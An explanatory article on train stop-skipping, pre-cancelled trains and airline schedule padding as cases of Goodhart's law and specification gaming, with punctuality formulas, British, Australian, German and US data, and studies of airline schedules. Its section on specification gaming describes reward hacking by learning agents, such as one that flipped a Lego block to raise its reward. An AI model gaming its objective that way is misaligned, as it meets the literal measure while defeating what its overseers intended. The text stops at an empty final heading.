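# Train stop-skipping and airline schedule padding as examples of Goodhart's law and specification gaming

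## Punctuality scores, Goodhart's law and specification gaming

A punctuality score is the share of counted arrivals that are less than a set number of minutes late. Governments, newspapers and passengers judge railways and airlines by these scores, but an operator can raise its score without improving its service. A train operator can make up time by having a late train skip scheduled stops, which is called stop-skipping, or it can cancel the train. An airline can publish a longer flight time, so that a flight that takes as long as before now arrives on schedule. Any added time beyond the journey's average duration is called schedule padding.

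Both practices are everyday illustrations of a problem that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated measure but misses its purpose. Economists and social scientists know a related idea as Goodhart's law. How well each illustration fits depends largely on what the punctuality score counts.

### The score and four ways to raise it

As a formula:

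punctuality score = (counted arrivals for which actual time − scheduled time < threshold) ÷ (all counted arrivals)

An early arrival gives a negative difference, so it counts as on time. Four things in the formula can change: the actual time, the scheduled time, the set of counted arrivals and the threshold. The table starts with five trains and a five-minute threshold, and shows the effect of changing each one separately. The entries are minutes after the scheduled time.

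| Arrival | Scheduled | Actual | As it happened | Every train 4 minutes faster | Timetable 4 minutes later | Without arrival E | Threshold of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00 | 09:01 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10:00 | 10:03 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 11:00 | 11:06 | 6 (late) | 2 | 2 | 6 (late) | 6 |
| D | 12:00 | 12:08 | 8 (late) | 4 | 4 | 8 (late) | 8 |
| E | 13:00 | 13:20 | 20 (late) | 16 (late) | 16 (late) | – | 20 (late) |
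| Score | | | 2 of 5, 40% | 4 of 5, 80% | 4 of 5, 80% | 2 of 4, 50% | 4 of 5, 80% |
| Time saved for passengers | | | – | 4 minutes | none | none | none |

Faster trains and a later timetable produce the same differences in every row and the same 80% score, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which happened. Only faster trains get passengers there sooner. The later timetable still has some value. The five trains ran 7.6 minutes late on average, so an arrival time four minutes later is a better forecast than the old one, and by the definition above it does not yet count as padding.

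If *k* of *n* arrivals are on time, dropping one late arrival from the count raises the punctuality score from *k*/*n* to *k*/(*n* − 1), whereas getting that arrival in on time raises it to (*k* + 1)/*n*. The first gain is *k*/(*n* − 1) times the second, and for a large operator this ratio is roughly the score itself. An operator at 90% therefore raises its score about nine-tenths as much by dropping a late train from the count as by running it on time. This works only where the rules allow the train to be left out. If a cancelled train stays in the denominator as a failure, cancelling it does not raise the score.

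Stop-skipping combines two of the four changes. The train runs faster for passengers going to the terminus, and the missed stations drop out of the count, or were never in it if the score covers only the terminus. Some rules prevent this by counting a train as a success only if it makes every booked stop, as Britain's Public Performance Measure does. Lateness thresholds are conventions, ranging from three minutes in another British rail measure to fifteen in American airline statistics.

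A punctuality score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. Passengers care about how long the whole journey takes, how reliable the arrival time is, and whether the train stops for them. The score ignores journey length, so a one-hour trip timetabled at ninety minutes scores perfectly. It measures reliability only coarsely, since a train six minutes late and a train sixty minutes late count the same. Missed stops count only if the rules include them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) illustrates the general point with schools: if reading and arithmetic each make up half of the measured outcome, then science, art and physical education have a weight of zero.

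Passengers' interests also conflict. When a train is twenty minutes late, skipping small stations helps passengers travelling to the terminus but hurts those waiting at the skipped stops. Manheim treats conflicting goals as a separate problem from gaming, because there may be no coherent way to combine them in one metric. Some apparent gaming on railways may therefore be a choice between two groups of passengers, and the punctuality score is a poor guide to whether the operator chose well.

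### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart met a version of this problem in monetary policy while advising the Bank of England, as he recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997). A study he helped write there in 1970 found a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because a stable relationship would let it steer the money supply through interest rates instead.

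Within a couple of years the equation had failed. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied, although the equation for a narrower measure still worked. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the relationship almost always broke down worst for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart's explanation for Britain is that the new regime encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. They offered so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, which raises the money figures without any increase in spending.

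Charles Goodhart stated the law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to refer to the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the usual wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

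The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had discussed the law in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

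Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's. Goodhart described a statistical relationship that broke down when the authorities relied on it. In his account, the banks were competing for business, not trying to make the money figures look good. A train operator or airline that the public judges on punctuality does have that incentive. This is closer to what the social scientist Donald Campbell described, probably before Goodhart: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Manheim also distinguishes Campbell's concern with participants who exploit a metric from Goodhart's concern with a relationship that breaks down when the rules change.

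*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name. In the regressional variant, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, so the operator with this year's best punctuality probably owes part of its score to luck. In the extremal variant, the push for a high score leads to conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks that relationship, as when a teacher notices that pupils in the front row get better marks and moves the weakest pupils there. In the adversarial variant, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks it.

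When operators use stop-skipping and schedule padding to raise a score, these practices belong mainly to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. They resemble what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In the cobra effect, a regulator rewards agents for improving a metric, which adds the metric to their existing goals. An agent then changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed. For a punctuality score, such causes include the scheduled times and the list of stops. A regulator who assumes the timetable is fixed will interpret every rise in the score as an improvement in how the service runs.

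How much people manipulate a measure depends on what the manipulation costs them. Hennessy and Goodhart model people who face a published prediction formula, such as a credit score, and can alter its inputs. Suppose an input has weight *β* in the formula, and shifting it by an amount *a* costs (*c*/2)*a*². The person gains *βa* and does best to choose *a* = *β*/*c*, so the shift is larger when the formula rewards the input more heavily and smaller when change is more expensive. A forecaster who knows these costs can subtract the expected shift and predict as accurately as before. People still bear the cost of manipulation, even though it no longer fools anyone.

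On that model, the popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong, because a measure used as a target can still be useful to readers who know how it gets distorted. Optimising a proxy can also help the intended goal, as when a punctuality target makes an operator repair its trains. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to distinguish formally between such cases and those where optimising the proxy harms the goal.

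### Specification gaming

AI researchers describe the same gap between measure and purpose, but they start from the behaviour rather than the measure. The definition in general use comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. It defines specification gaming as a behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended ...". The post's first examples are human. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and soon his food and drink turn to metal too. A student rewarded for doing well on homework copies the right answers from a classmate and learns nothing.

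The definition does not require bad faith. Midas wrote the specification himself and suffered for it, while the student presumably knows what the teacher wants and takes the shortcut anyway. A railway regulator who sets a careless target is roughly in Midas's position, and an operator who skips stops to meet that target is in the student's.

Krakovna and colleagues apply the term "specification gaming" mainly to software agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward, where it is also called reward hacking. One such agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. The researchers attribute such behaviour to a flawed specification, since the learning algorithm works as designed. Better algorithms can make the problem worse because they may find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would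 miss.

Specification gaming and Goodhart's law overlap but are not the same, because Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure, while specification gaming is something a person or organization does. An operator that skips one stop a year to protect its punctuality score is gaming the specification, but the score stays about as informative as before. A score can also overstate an operator's quality without any gaming, as when the operator tops the rankings after a mild winter.

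Applying the definition to a railway or an airline requires knowing what outcome the people who set the target wanted, and that is often the hard part. A longer, more realistic timetable satisfies a regulator who wants passengers to know when they will arrive, but not one who wants shorter journeys. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from welcome to unwelcome, with no objective way to tell them apart. They put Move 37, which surprised human experts when the program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, at the welcome end. The four extra minutes in the timetable above could fall at either end, depending on which regulator set the target.

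## Trains that miss stops: Britain, Melbourne and Germany

In April 2018 the BBC reported that about 160 trains a day in Britain were missing scheduled stops. Its article, *Across Britain 160 trains a day missed stops, figures reveal*, used figures obtained through a freedom of information request to Network Rail, which runs the tracks and signals. The figures show that more than 52,500 trains missed stops between 1 April 2017 and 23 February 2018, or nearly nine in every thousand of the six million planned.

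Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which ran the Southern, Thameslink, Great Northern and Gatwick Express services around London, accounted for 16,000 of them. Transport Network's *Congested network sees 160 trains a day skip stations* puts GTR's rate in that period at 17 in every thousand trains. Over four years GTR averaged 14 in every thousand, compared with 11 at South Western Railway and 10 at Southeastern. The national figure had risen from about 116 trains a day in 2014–15.

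Some passengers suspected that operators skipped stops to meet their targets. In a comment on Railnews' *Stop-skipping figures blamed on railway congestion* (2018), a reader in Haywards Heath, on one of GTR's lines, argued that a late train escapes a fine if it skips stops and reaches its destination. By that logic, he wrote, operators could meet every target by stopping only at the two ends of the line. Transport Scotland's *Stop skipping on services between Edinburgh and Glasgow* records that a member of the public asked the government how often ScotRail had skipped stops in the rush hour "in order for them to meet their performance targets". Neither offered evidence of the operator's motive.

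GTR replied that it skipped stops only as a last resort, when a late train would otherwise prolong the disruption. It also denied having any financial incentive to skip them, saying that a missed stop counts as a partial cancellation and brings a penalty. The Department for Transport said that operators skipped fewer than 1% of stops and that the practice "helps restore the timetable, benefiting many more people across the wider network".

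### The operational case

Stop-skipping can reduce the total delay on a busy railway. Calder (2018), in *British trains miss out stations 1,000 times a week*, explains that each stop in south-east England typically adds two minutes to a journey. Non-stop trains cover the 25 miles between Brighton and Gatwick in 24 minutes, and trains that stop at all seven stations in between take 14 minutes longer. A late train that skips some of those stations can recover much of its delay, get out of the way of faster trains behind it and start its return journey on time.

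Skipping stops helps passengers overall if few enough of them need the skipped stations. Suppose a late train carries 400 people, skipping three stations saves six minutes, and anyone bound for those stations arrives 30 minutes later. Skipping then reduces the total delay on board if fewer than about 67 people wanted to get off there. Counting the people waiting at the skipped stations lowers that threshold, while counting passengers on the trains behind, who are also delayed less, raises it.

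Controllers have often had to guess at these quantities. For *Review of Rail Performance Incentives* (Le Masurier, Robertson and Salter, 2020), the consultancy SYSTRA interviewed more than 50 people from the rail industry on behalf of the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). One manager said that until recently the control room had not known how many people were on its trains, and that it now had averages from past counts. The operational defence is therefore sound in principle, but it does not show that controllers chose well on a given day.

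### What a missed stop does to the scores

When the BBC published its figures, Britain's main measure of punctuality was the Public Performance Measure (PPM), the share of trains that reach their final destination less than five minutes late, or less than ten for long-distance operators. According to ORR's *Passenger rail performance Quality and methodology report* (2024), a train that misses even one booked stop also fails PPM, however punctually it arrives. This undercuts the passengers' accusation, because a late train cannot pass by skipping stops.

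A missed stop also affects reliability statistics. ORR's Cancellations measure is the number of cancelled trains as a share of trains planned. A train that runs less than half its planned distance counts as one full cancellation. A train counts as a part cancellation, worth half, if it runs at least half the distance but doesn't finish, or if it finishes but misses one or more stations.

These definitions still leave some incentives to skip. What follows is inference from the rules, not evidence of what operators did.

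Once a train is too late to pass PPM, skipping its remaining stops can't make its PPM result any worse. Skipping them counts as half a cancellation, but it may allow the train's next service, or the trains behind it, to pass. According to ORR, an older measure that combined cancellations with trains at least 30 minutes late existed partly to prevent a related problem, in which controllers and signallers treated trains as "written off" once they had exceeded their PPM threshold.

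The half-cancellation is also the same whether a train misses one small station or eight, so once an operator has skipped one stop, skipping more does not worsen its score on this measure. A count of individual stops would include each one missed, and some British services now have such a count. Thameslink (2026) reports the percentage of station stops cancelled, with a target, for each of the four brands that GTR ran in 2018. In the four weeks to 27 June 2026 the figures ranged from 3.6% to 7.0%, and three of the four brands missed their target. These percentages presumably include the stops of trains cancelled outright, so they are not comparable with the 2018 figures.

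The measure that the industry now emphasises has the largest gap. Scores based on individual stations replaced PPM as the leading measure in 2019, and the industry has since settled on Time to 3, the share of recorded station stops that trains reach less than three minutes late. A stop is recorded only if it has both a scheduled and an actual time, so a station that the train runs past is not counted.

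Suppose a train is four minutes late with ten stops left. If it makes them all without recovering any time, it scores 0 out of 10 on Time to 3. If it skips the next three and recovers three minutes, it scores 7 out of 7. The table compares the two options on four measures, assuming a five-minute PPM threshold, a train every half hour and equal numbers of passengers getting off at each of the ten stations.

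| Measure | Makes all ten stops | Skips three, recovers three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to 3 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| PPM | pass | fail |
| Cancellations | 0 | ½ |
| Average Passenger Lateness | 4 minutes | 14.2 minutes |

Skipping stops turns a complete failure on Time to 3 into a perfect result, but it turns a pass on PPM into a failure. The accusation was therefore weaker in 2018, when PPM was the main measure, than it would be today.

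Average Passenger Lateness, in the last row, estimates how late passengers are when they get off. If a train skips a station, ORR assumes that passengers going there arrive late by one and a half times the interval between trains, or 45 minutes on a half-hourly service. In the example, three stations at 45 minutes and seven at one minute average 14.2 minutes. Skipping would improve this score only if trains ran about every seven minutes or more often, which is roughly when a missed stop becomes a minor inconvenience.

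Average Passenger Lateness would cover most of what Time to 3 leaves out, but ORR calculates it only at selected monitoring points, mainly larger stations, and assigns passengers for the stations in between to the next point along the line. If a train skips a small station and reaches the next monitoring point on time, the measure appears to count the stranded passengers as punctual. It also excludes the extra delay from missed connections.

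Skipped stops probably inflate Britain's national punctuality score by less than one percentage point. In January to March 2026, trains reached 18.4 million of 21.3 million recorded stops within three minutes, or 86.4%, according to ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2026). If operators had skipped 1% of stops, the maximum the Department for Transport gave in 2018, and each had counted as a failure, the score would have been about 85.5%. The distortion could be larger on a line where controllers skip stops often.

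ORR's *Passenger rail performance* for April to June 2026, published on 17 September, reports Time to 3 at 85.0% and Cancellations at 4.1%. In the previous quarter, Cancellations were 3.2%, from 40,800 full and 39,300 part cancellations. Part cancellations include trains that stopped short of their destination, so the count does not show how many trains skipped stations.

### What the contracts rewarded

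GTR's claim that it had no financial incentive is only partly convincing. The standard franchise agreement rewarded or penalised operators against benchmarks for cancellations, delay minutes they caused and trains with too few carriages. A skipped stop made the cancellations figure worse, as GTR said. But if skipping prevented enough delay to other trains, it improved the figure for delay minutes, and the operator might have gained overall, depending on the payment rates in its contract.

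The interviews by Le Masurier and colleagues contain one frank admission that a target changed how trains ran. In that case, fear of a penalty led the operator to keep a late train running when it would otherwise have cut the journey short. A manager at a train company said that when the company was close to breaching its cancellations benchmark, the control team might let a late train run through to its destination so that it would not count as a cancellation. The manager said this was "not ideal for customers", but the company had to consider its own interests.

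Another operations manager said performance targets were the main influence on day-to-day decisions. In severe weather, this manager's company normally cancelled some trains so that the rest could run on time, accepting a worse reliability figure for better punctuality. But when bad weather coincided with a large sporting event, it ran the full timetable and accepted the delays, because passengers needed the space.

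Other control room staff told the interviewers that they knew little about the contracts and cared most about keeping people moving. Several described choosing the least bad option under time pressure, such as cancelling one train so that later trains could leave on time. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and people rarely volunteer that they manipulate statistics. Still, their accounts suggest that targets and passengers' interests often favour the same decision, so it is hard to identify the motive from the decision alone.

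### Trains withdrawn the night before

British operators have had a more effective way to protect their figures than skipping stops. ORR judges trains against the timetable as it stands at 22:00 the previous evening. If an operator withdraws a train before then, the train does not count towards Cancellations, PPM, Time to 3 or Average Passenger Lateness. The industry calls this P-coding, after the code that staff enter for the withdrawn train.

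ORR wrote to all operators on 19 January 2023, asking them to help end P-coding for shortages of staff or trains. They were to report every case until it ended. The first results, in ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2023), cover the four weeks to 4 February. In that period, TransPennine Express, which serves northern England and Scotland, withdrew 1,048 trains completely and 312 in part for lack of crew. Its official cancellations score was 8.9%, but ORR's adjusted score, which adds the withdrawn trains back, was 23.7%.

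Those two percentages imply that about 6,500 trains remained in TransPennine's plan, so the company had removed roughly one train in seven before the official count began. Adding back 56 trains raised the figure for Grand Central, a much smaller operator, from 5.9% to 15.8%. The figure for England and Wales rose only from 3.5% to 3.8%, because just seven of the 23 operators that replied had any such cases.

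The figures do not show that operators withdrew these trains to improve their scores. TransPennine reported a shortage of crew, and passengers are better off hearing about a cancellation the evening before than on the platform. But whatever the reason, the official score left out most of the trains those passengers lost.

ORR then struggled to get these trains counted as cancellations. In March 2023 it told the industry to change how these trains were recorded, and said it would publish the data until the practice ceased (*ORR calls for full cancellation figures to be published*, Railnews, 2023). More than a year later, *Late notice pre-cancellations* (Helfet, 2024), a letter from an ORR deputy director, described several conflicting approaches. Many operators recoded the trains so that they counted as cancellations, others left them out, and some never cancelled in advance.

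They also disagreed about what counted as a cancellation. Network Rail and some others argued that a train withdrawn before 22:00 was never part of the day's plan, even if the public had seen it advertised as cancelled. Helfet replied that this argument was unlikely to make sense to passengers. Nine operators still recorded P-coded trains in August and September 2024, according to ORR's *P-coded cancellations*.

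By January to March 2026, the official and adjusted figures for Great Britain were both 3.2%, so P-coding for shortages no longer makes a visible difference nationally. But the adjustment covers only shortages of staff and trains, so neither figure includes trains withdrawn in advance because of severe weather or lengthy track problems.

### Melbourne and slack in the timetable

In Melbourne the argument centred on the Altona loop, a stretch of the Werribee line with three suburban stations. A late train can skip all three by taking the direct track. Before 2017 the state's contract with the operator, Metro Trains, tied bonuses and penalties to performance, and critics saw the bypasses as a way for Metro to protect its punctuality figures. Whether Metro was fined for the bypasses was disputed. Such fines would have made skipping the loop a much less attractive way to earn a bonus.

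Monthly figures on skipped stations appeared from 2015, and the share of services affected fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. The contract that began in 2017 then added penalties for skipping. Publicity may have discouraged the practice, but other changes on the network could also have contributed. Even at 0.5%, skipping could have directly added at most half a percentage point to the punctuality score, and only if every train that skipped would otherwise have been late. It could also have raised the score indirectly by reducing delays to the trains behind.

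An operator that can no longer skip stops without much penalty can still ask for a slower timetable. One British manager told Le Masurier and colleagues that "the train plan is an exam paper" and that the company sets its own paper. Where the score covers only the terminus, as PPM does apart from its rule on missed stops, the operator needs the least extra time if it adds it just before the last station. A score that covers every station requires slack along the whole route.

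Slack in a railway timetable is visible to passengers, since a train that arrives early must wait with them on board until its advertised departure time. Evidence from 2025 of long waits at Melbourne stations is consistent with slack having replaced stop-skipping, but does not prove that it did, because trains also wait for crews, signals and other trains. A proper test would compare scheduled journey times before and after 2017 with the time trains actually needed, and would count added minutes as padding only where they exceeded the average delay.

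Commercial pressure can also discourage padding. Several of the British interviewees complained that competition for franchises had rewarded bidders for tightening timetables and running more trains, which left too little slack to recover from delays. When an operator is under that pressure, adding time to its timetable might improve the service for passengers.

### The allegations against Deutsche Bahn

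In September 2025 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, had cancelled late trains to improve its punctuality statistics. The magazine cited the long-distance train ICE 616 as one example. Deutsche Bahn denied cancelling trains for that purpose.

Deutsche Bahn has an incentive to cancel very late trains, because it counts a train as punctual if it is less than six minutes late and leaves cancelled trains out of the punctuality score. Britain's PPM protects against this by counting a cancelled or curtailed train as a failure. Whether Deutsche Bahn cancels trains to improve its score is disputed. Cancelling a very late train can also put the train and its crew back in position for their next journey, so the same decision could serve the timetable, the statistics or both. Determining the motive would require knowing what the dispatchers were told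 and what they would have done if cancelled trains had counted as late.

A handful of cancellations like that of ICE 616 could not noticeably change Deutsche Bahn's annual punctuality figure. About 60% of its long-distance trains were punctual in 2025. Raising that to 61% purely by cancelling late trains would mean removing about one train in sixty, or 4% of all late trains. Individual cases could still show that staff were thinking about the statistics. The low score does not rule out manipulation, since a railway can manipulate its figures and still do badly.

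## Airlines that lengthen their scheduled flight times

American airlines set the arrival times that the government uses to measure their punctuality. Under a rule that the US Department of Transportation issued in September 1987, a flight is on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes after the arrival time in the airline's own published schedule, as it stands on the day of the flight. eCFR's *Airline Service Quality Performance Reports* (1987) gives the current text of the rule, which is Part 234 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

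The rule requires airlines with at least 0.5% of domestic passenger revenue (1% before 2018) to report every month. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Technical Directive No 40 On Time 2026* (2025) continues this requirement for 2026.

Cancelling a late flight does not help an airline's score. The official measure treats cancelled and diverted flights as late, as the economists Mayer and Sinai point out in *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*. It excludes only flights that an airline removes from its booking system more than seven days before departure, much as the British measure excludes trains withdrawn the night before. But an airline can improve its score by lengthening the scheduled block time, the published time from leaving the departure gate to reaching the arrival gate.

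The table shows what happens as an airline publishes longer times for an invented flight that always leaves on time. The flight's actual gate-to-gate times follow a normal distribution with an average of 145 minutes and a standard deviation of 12 minutes.

| Published time | Minutes above the average | On time under the 15-minute rule | In by the published minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | −3 | 84% | 40% |
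| 145 | 0 | 89% | 50% |
| 150 | 5 | 95% | 66% |
| 158 | 13 | 99% | 86% |

Lengthening the schedule from 142 to 150 minutes raises the official score from about 84% to 95%, though no flight lands any earlier. The first three of those eight minutes bring the schedule up to the true average, and only the other five are padding. To reach 95% with a 142-minute schedule, the airline would have to make every flight eight minutes faster or cut the standard deviation from 12 minutes to about 7.

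Real delays are more spread out than this. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (Lemay and Bastin, 2026) covers 652,781 departures and arrivals at one large international airport between 2019 and 2025. About 70% were on time, and the standard deviation of the delays was 67 minutes. Adding eight minutes to the scheduled time makes a late flight count as on time only if it would have been 15 to 22 minutes late.

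### Published and actual times, 1997–2017

*Where did the time go?* (Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem, 2018) gives the most detailed account of US airline schedules. It covers every route that the same airline flew each year from 1995 to 2017, a total of 1,038 combinations of airline and route. The data include about 43 million flights from 1997 onwards, roughly a third of US domestic flights, all by American, Alaska, Delta, Southwest or United.

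Published times on these routes rose by 8.1% over the period. Zhang and colleagues defined padding as the difference between a flight's published time and the average actual time on that route in the previous two years. Padding accounts for 4.1 percentage points of the increase, longer time on the ground between gate and runway for 3.4, and longer time in the air for 0.6. Nearly half of the increase therefore came from slower journeys, mostly because aircraft spent longer taxiing and queuing.

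Delta lengthened its scheduled time from Albuquerque to Atlanta by more than the flights slowed down. In 1997 the average flight took 170 minutes and Delta scheduled 167. By 2017 the average had risen by four minutes, to 174, but the scheduled time had risen by sixteen, to 183, which left nine minutes of padding.

### How an airline might choose the published time

Zhang and colleagues explain these choices with the newsvendor model, which is standard in operations research. A newsvendor has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, and risks either unsold copies or lost sales. An airline similarly has to publish a flight time months before it knows how long the flight will take.

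Let *T* be the published time and *t* the actual time. Each published minute costs an amount *c*, in crew pay and in time that passengers set aside for the trip. Each minute of lateness costs *l*, in rescheduling and in passengers who book elsewhere next time. The airline chooses *T* to minimise the expected value of

*cT* + *l* × max(*t* − *T*, 0)

One more published minute costs *c* for certain and saves *l* whenever the flight would otherwise have been late. The airline should therefore keep adding minutes until *l* × Pr(*t* > *T*) = *c*, which gives an on-time target of

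*f* = Pr(*t* < *T*) = 1 − *c*/*l*

If *c* is larger than *l*, the target is zero. (Equation 3 in the 2018 draft prints "min" where it should have "max". With "min", the target could never rise above zero.) When actual times are normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best published time is

*T* = *μ* + *zσ*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that gives the probability *f*. "On time" in this model means by the published minute, without the 15 minutes' grace, so the targets correspond to the last column of the table above.

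If a late minute on the invented flight costs the airline three times as much as a minute of published time, the airline aims for *f* = 2/3. That makes *z* about 0.43 and the published time 150 minutes. If a late minute costs only 1.67 times as much, the target falls to 40% and the published time to 142 minutes.

The padding term *zσ* can grow for two reasons. If flights become less predictable, *σ* rises, and the airline needs more padding to meet the same target. With *z* at 0.43, if the standard deviation rises from 12 to 15 minutes, the padding rises from about 5 minutes to 6.5. Zhang and colleagues call this variability padding. If the airline raises its target instead, *z* increases, which they call strategic padding.

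The draft separates the two by estimating how padding would have changed if only one of them had moved since 1997. Higher targets explain about 90% of the growth in padding according to its chart, and 95% or 96% according to figures elsewhere in the text. With any of these figures, strategic padding accounts for about 45% of the total increase in published times.

The word "strategic" claims more than this calculation can show. Zhang and colleagues inferred airlines' targets from their schedules rather than observing them, so the strategic part includes everything that variability does not explain. An airline that had become more worried about missed connections would look the same as one that wanted a better place in the rankings. They leave it to later research to determine whether the government's published rankings encouraged padding.

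The model explains more than 99% of the variation in published times, but mainly because long flights have long schedules, so its close fit does not settle the matter. A similar regression by Mayer and Sinai, on data from 1988 to 2000, fits equally well.

### The rule came first

For more than a decade after the 1987 rule, airlines hardly padded their schedules by this definition. In *Why Do Airlines Systematically Schedule Their Flights to Arrive Late?*, Mayer and Sinai (2003) examined nearly 67 million flights from 1988 to 2000 and found that scheduled and actual gate-to-gate times both averaged 117 minutes. Most flights were scheduled at or slightly below the median actual time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as very close to the minimum that federal regulations allowed, because the limits on pilots' working hours implicitly require realistic block times.

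Airlines also made no allowance in their schedules for leaving the gate late, although flights left 7.8 minutes late on average. They published flight times of about 117 minutes in both October and January, but the typical journey took 122 minutes in October and 127 in January, counted from the scheduled departure.

Less predictable flights had slightly shorter schedules, which follows from the newsvendor formula when the target is below 50%. In that case *z* is negative, so a larger *σ* shortens the published time. Zhang and colleagues estimated *z* for each year in two ways. In the simpler estimates, *z* stays close to zero until 2008 and then climbs to about 0.38 in 2015–2017. When they control for airline, airport and date, it rises much less, to 0.12.

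Forbes, Yuan and Lederman (2018), in *Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?*, also found that schedules lengthened most in later years. For the same airline, route and calendar month, scheduled flight times were about eight minutes longer in 2016 than in 1990, with the largest increases after 2008. Actual flight times rose by less, so arrival delays fell even though flights took longer.

In *The Impact of Airline Flight Schedules on Flight Delays*, Deshpande and Arıkan (2012) found that for a large share of flights in 2007, airlines behaved as if arriving early cost them more than arriving late. But according to Zhang and colleagues' account of the same study, about two-thirds of flights that year already had schedules longer than their historical average. By 2017, the proportion was 88%.

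A rule from 1987 cannot by itself explain a change that came mostly after 2008. Something else must have made a high on-time score more valuable to airlines or a long schedule less costly.

One possible explanation is a change in how people buy tickets. Before the internet, travel agents' booking systems listed flights partly by scheduled duration, so a longer published time could move a flight down the list. Punctuality figures for individual flights existed, but passengers had trouble finding them. Fan (2019) notes in *Schedule creep* that booking websites later began to show these figures, which gave airlines a new reason to care about them. This explanation fits the direction of the change, but neither study tests it.

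Weaker competition is another reason airlines lengthen their schedules. According to Zhang and colleagues, the other airlines' implied on-time targets were 4.5 percentage points lower two years after a new airline entered a route, and 3.9 points higher when an airline left. On the invented flight, changes of that size would alter the published time by about a minute and a half.

This result suggests that competition pushes airlines towards shorter published times, perhaps because passengers compare durations more than punctuality records. Mergers would then have weakened that pressure. The result runs against the idea that airlines pad schedules to beat their rivals on punctuality, but entries and exits may have had causes that also affected schedules. Fan found the opposite pattern in a worldwide sample, where airlines with a growing share of the flights on a route tended to shorten their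 published times.

Fan's sample covers 100 busy routes in both directions from 1986 to 2016. After adjusting for traffic, congestion, aircraft type, oil prices and other factors, he found that published times had grown by 6.2 to 9.8 minutes per flight. Crowded airspace added another 4.1 minutes to flights over the busy parts of Europe and 8.9 minutes to flights over the busy parts of China. Schedules lengthened outside the United States too, so American reporting rules cannot be the whole explanation. But Fan analysed schedules, not actual flight times, so the unexplained growth may not all be padding.

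He mentions two other causes that do little to explain American padding. Some airlines flew more slowly to save fuel as oil prices rose, but flying slowly also lengthens actual flight times, and time in the air hardly changed on the American routes. European Union law requires airlines to compensate passengers for long delays, measured against the schedule. This gives airlines a reason to lengthen schedules in Europe, but not on US domestic routes.

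*Airline Mitigation of Propagated Delays* (Brueckner, Czerny and Gaggero, 2019) cites a study by Forbes, Lederman and Wither, which found that padding grew more among airlines large enough to have to report. This is the best evidence that the measure itself affects padding. Larger airlines also differ in other ways, such as having more connecting passengers, but the finding makes it likely that reporting contributed to padding once other conditions had changed.

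AirInsight's *US Airlines and Schedule Padding*, a 2026 industry analysis, says that airlines still pad their schedules and publish noticeably different times for the same pair of cities. It does not give an updated estimate of how much of the difference is padding.

### The case for a longer schedule

Passengers use the schedule to plan, and schedules in the 1990s understated how long journeys took. In Mayer and Sinai's data, the average flight arrived 125 minutes after its scheduled departure, but the average published time was 117 minutes. Airlines would have had to add nearly eight minutes to their schedules for the average flight to arrive on time. In Zhang and colleagues' data for 2017, the gap between the average published and gate-to-gate times was only about five minutes. Some of the padding measured against gate-to-gate times may therefore be a correction for late departures.

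Schedules can also follow congestion quite closely. *Further Investigations into the Causes of Flight Delays* (Rupp, 2007) looked at flights from Boston to New York's LaGuardia airport in July 2003. Airlines published flight times of 63 to 74 minutes depending on the hour, with the longest times for 8 a.m. departures. On average, those flights took within a minute of their published time. A single published time for the whole day would have been less informative.

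*Airline Schedule Padding Isn't Cheating* (2010), a post on the airline blog Cranky Flier, defends padding as a balance between efficiency and customer satisfaction. Realistic arrival times let an airline sell connections that passengers can make, which reduces the cost of rebooking those who miss them.

Padding is harder to justify as a way to keep one late flight from delaying the next. Brueckner and colleagues modelled an aircraft that makes two flights in a row. In the model's best schedule, extra time on the ground between the flights and extra time in the second flight's schedule absorb the knock-on delay. Padding the first flight isn't used for this, because ground time can absorb the same delay without making the first flight look early. But ground time doesn't improve the first flight's punctuality score, so an airline that cares about its ranking has a reason to add the minutes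 to that flight's scheduled time instead.

### What padding costs

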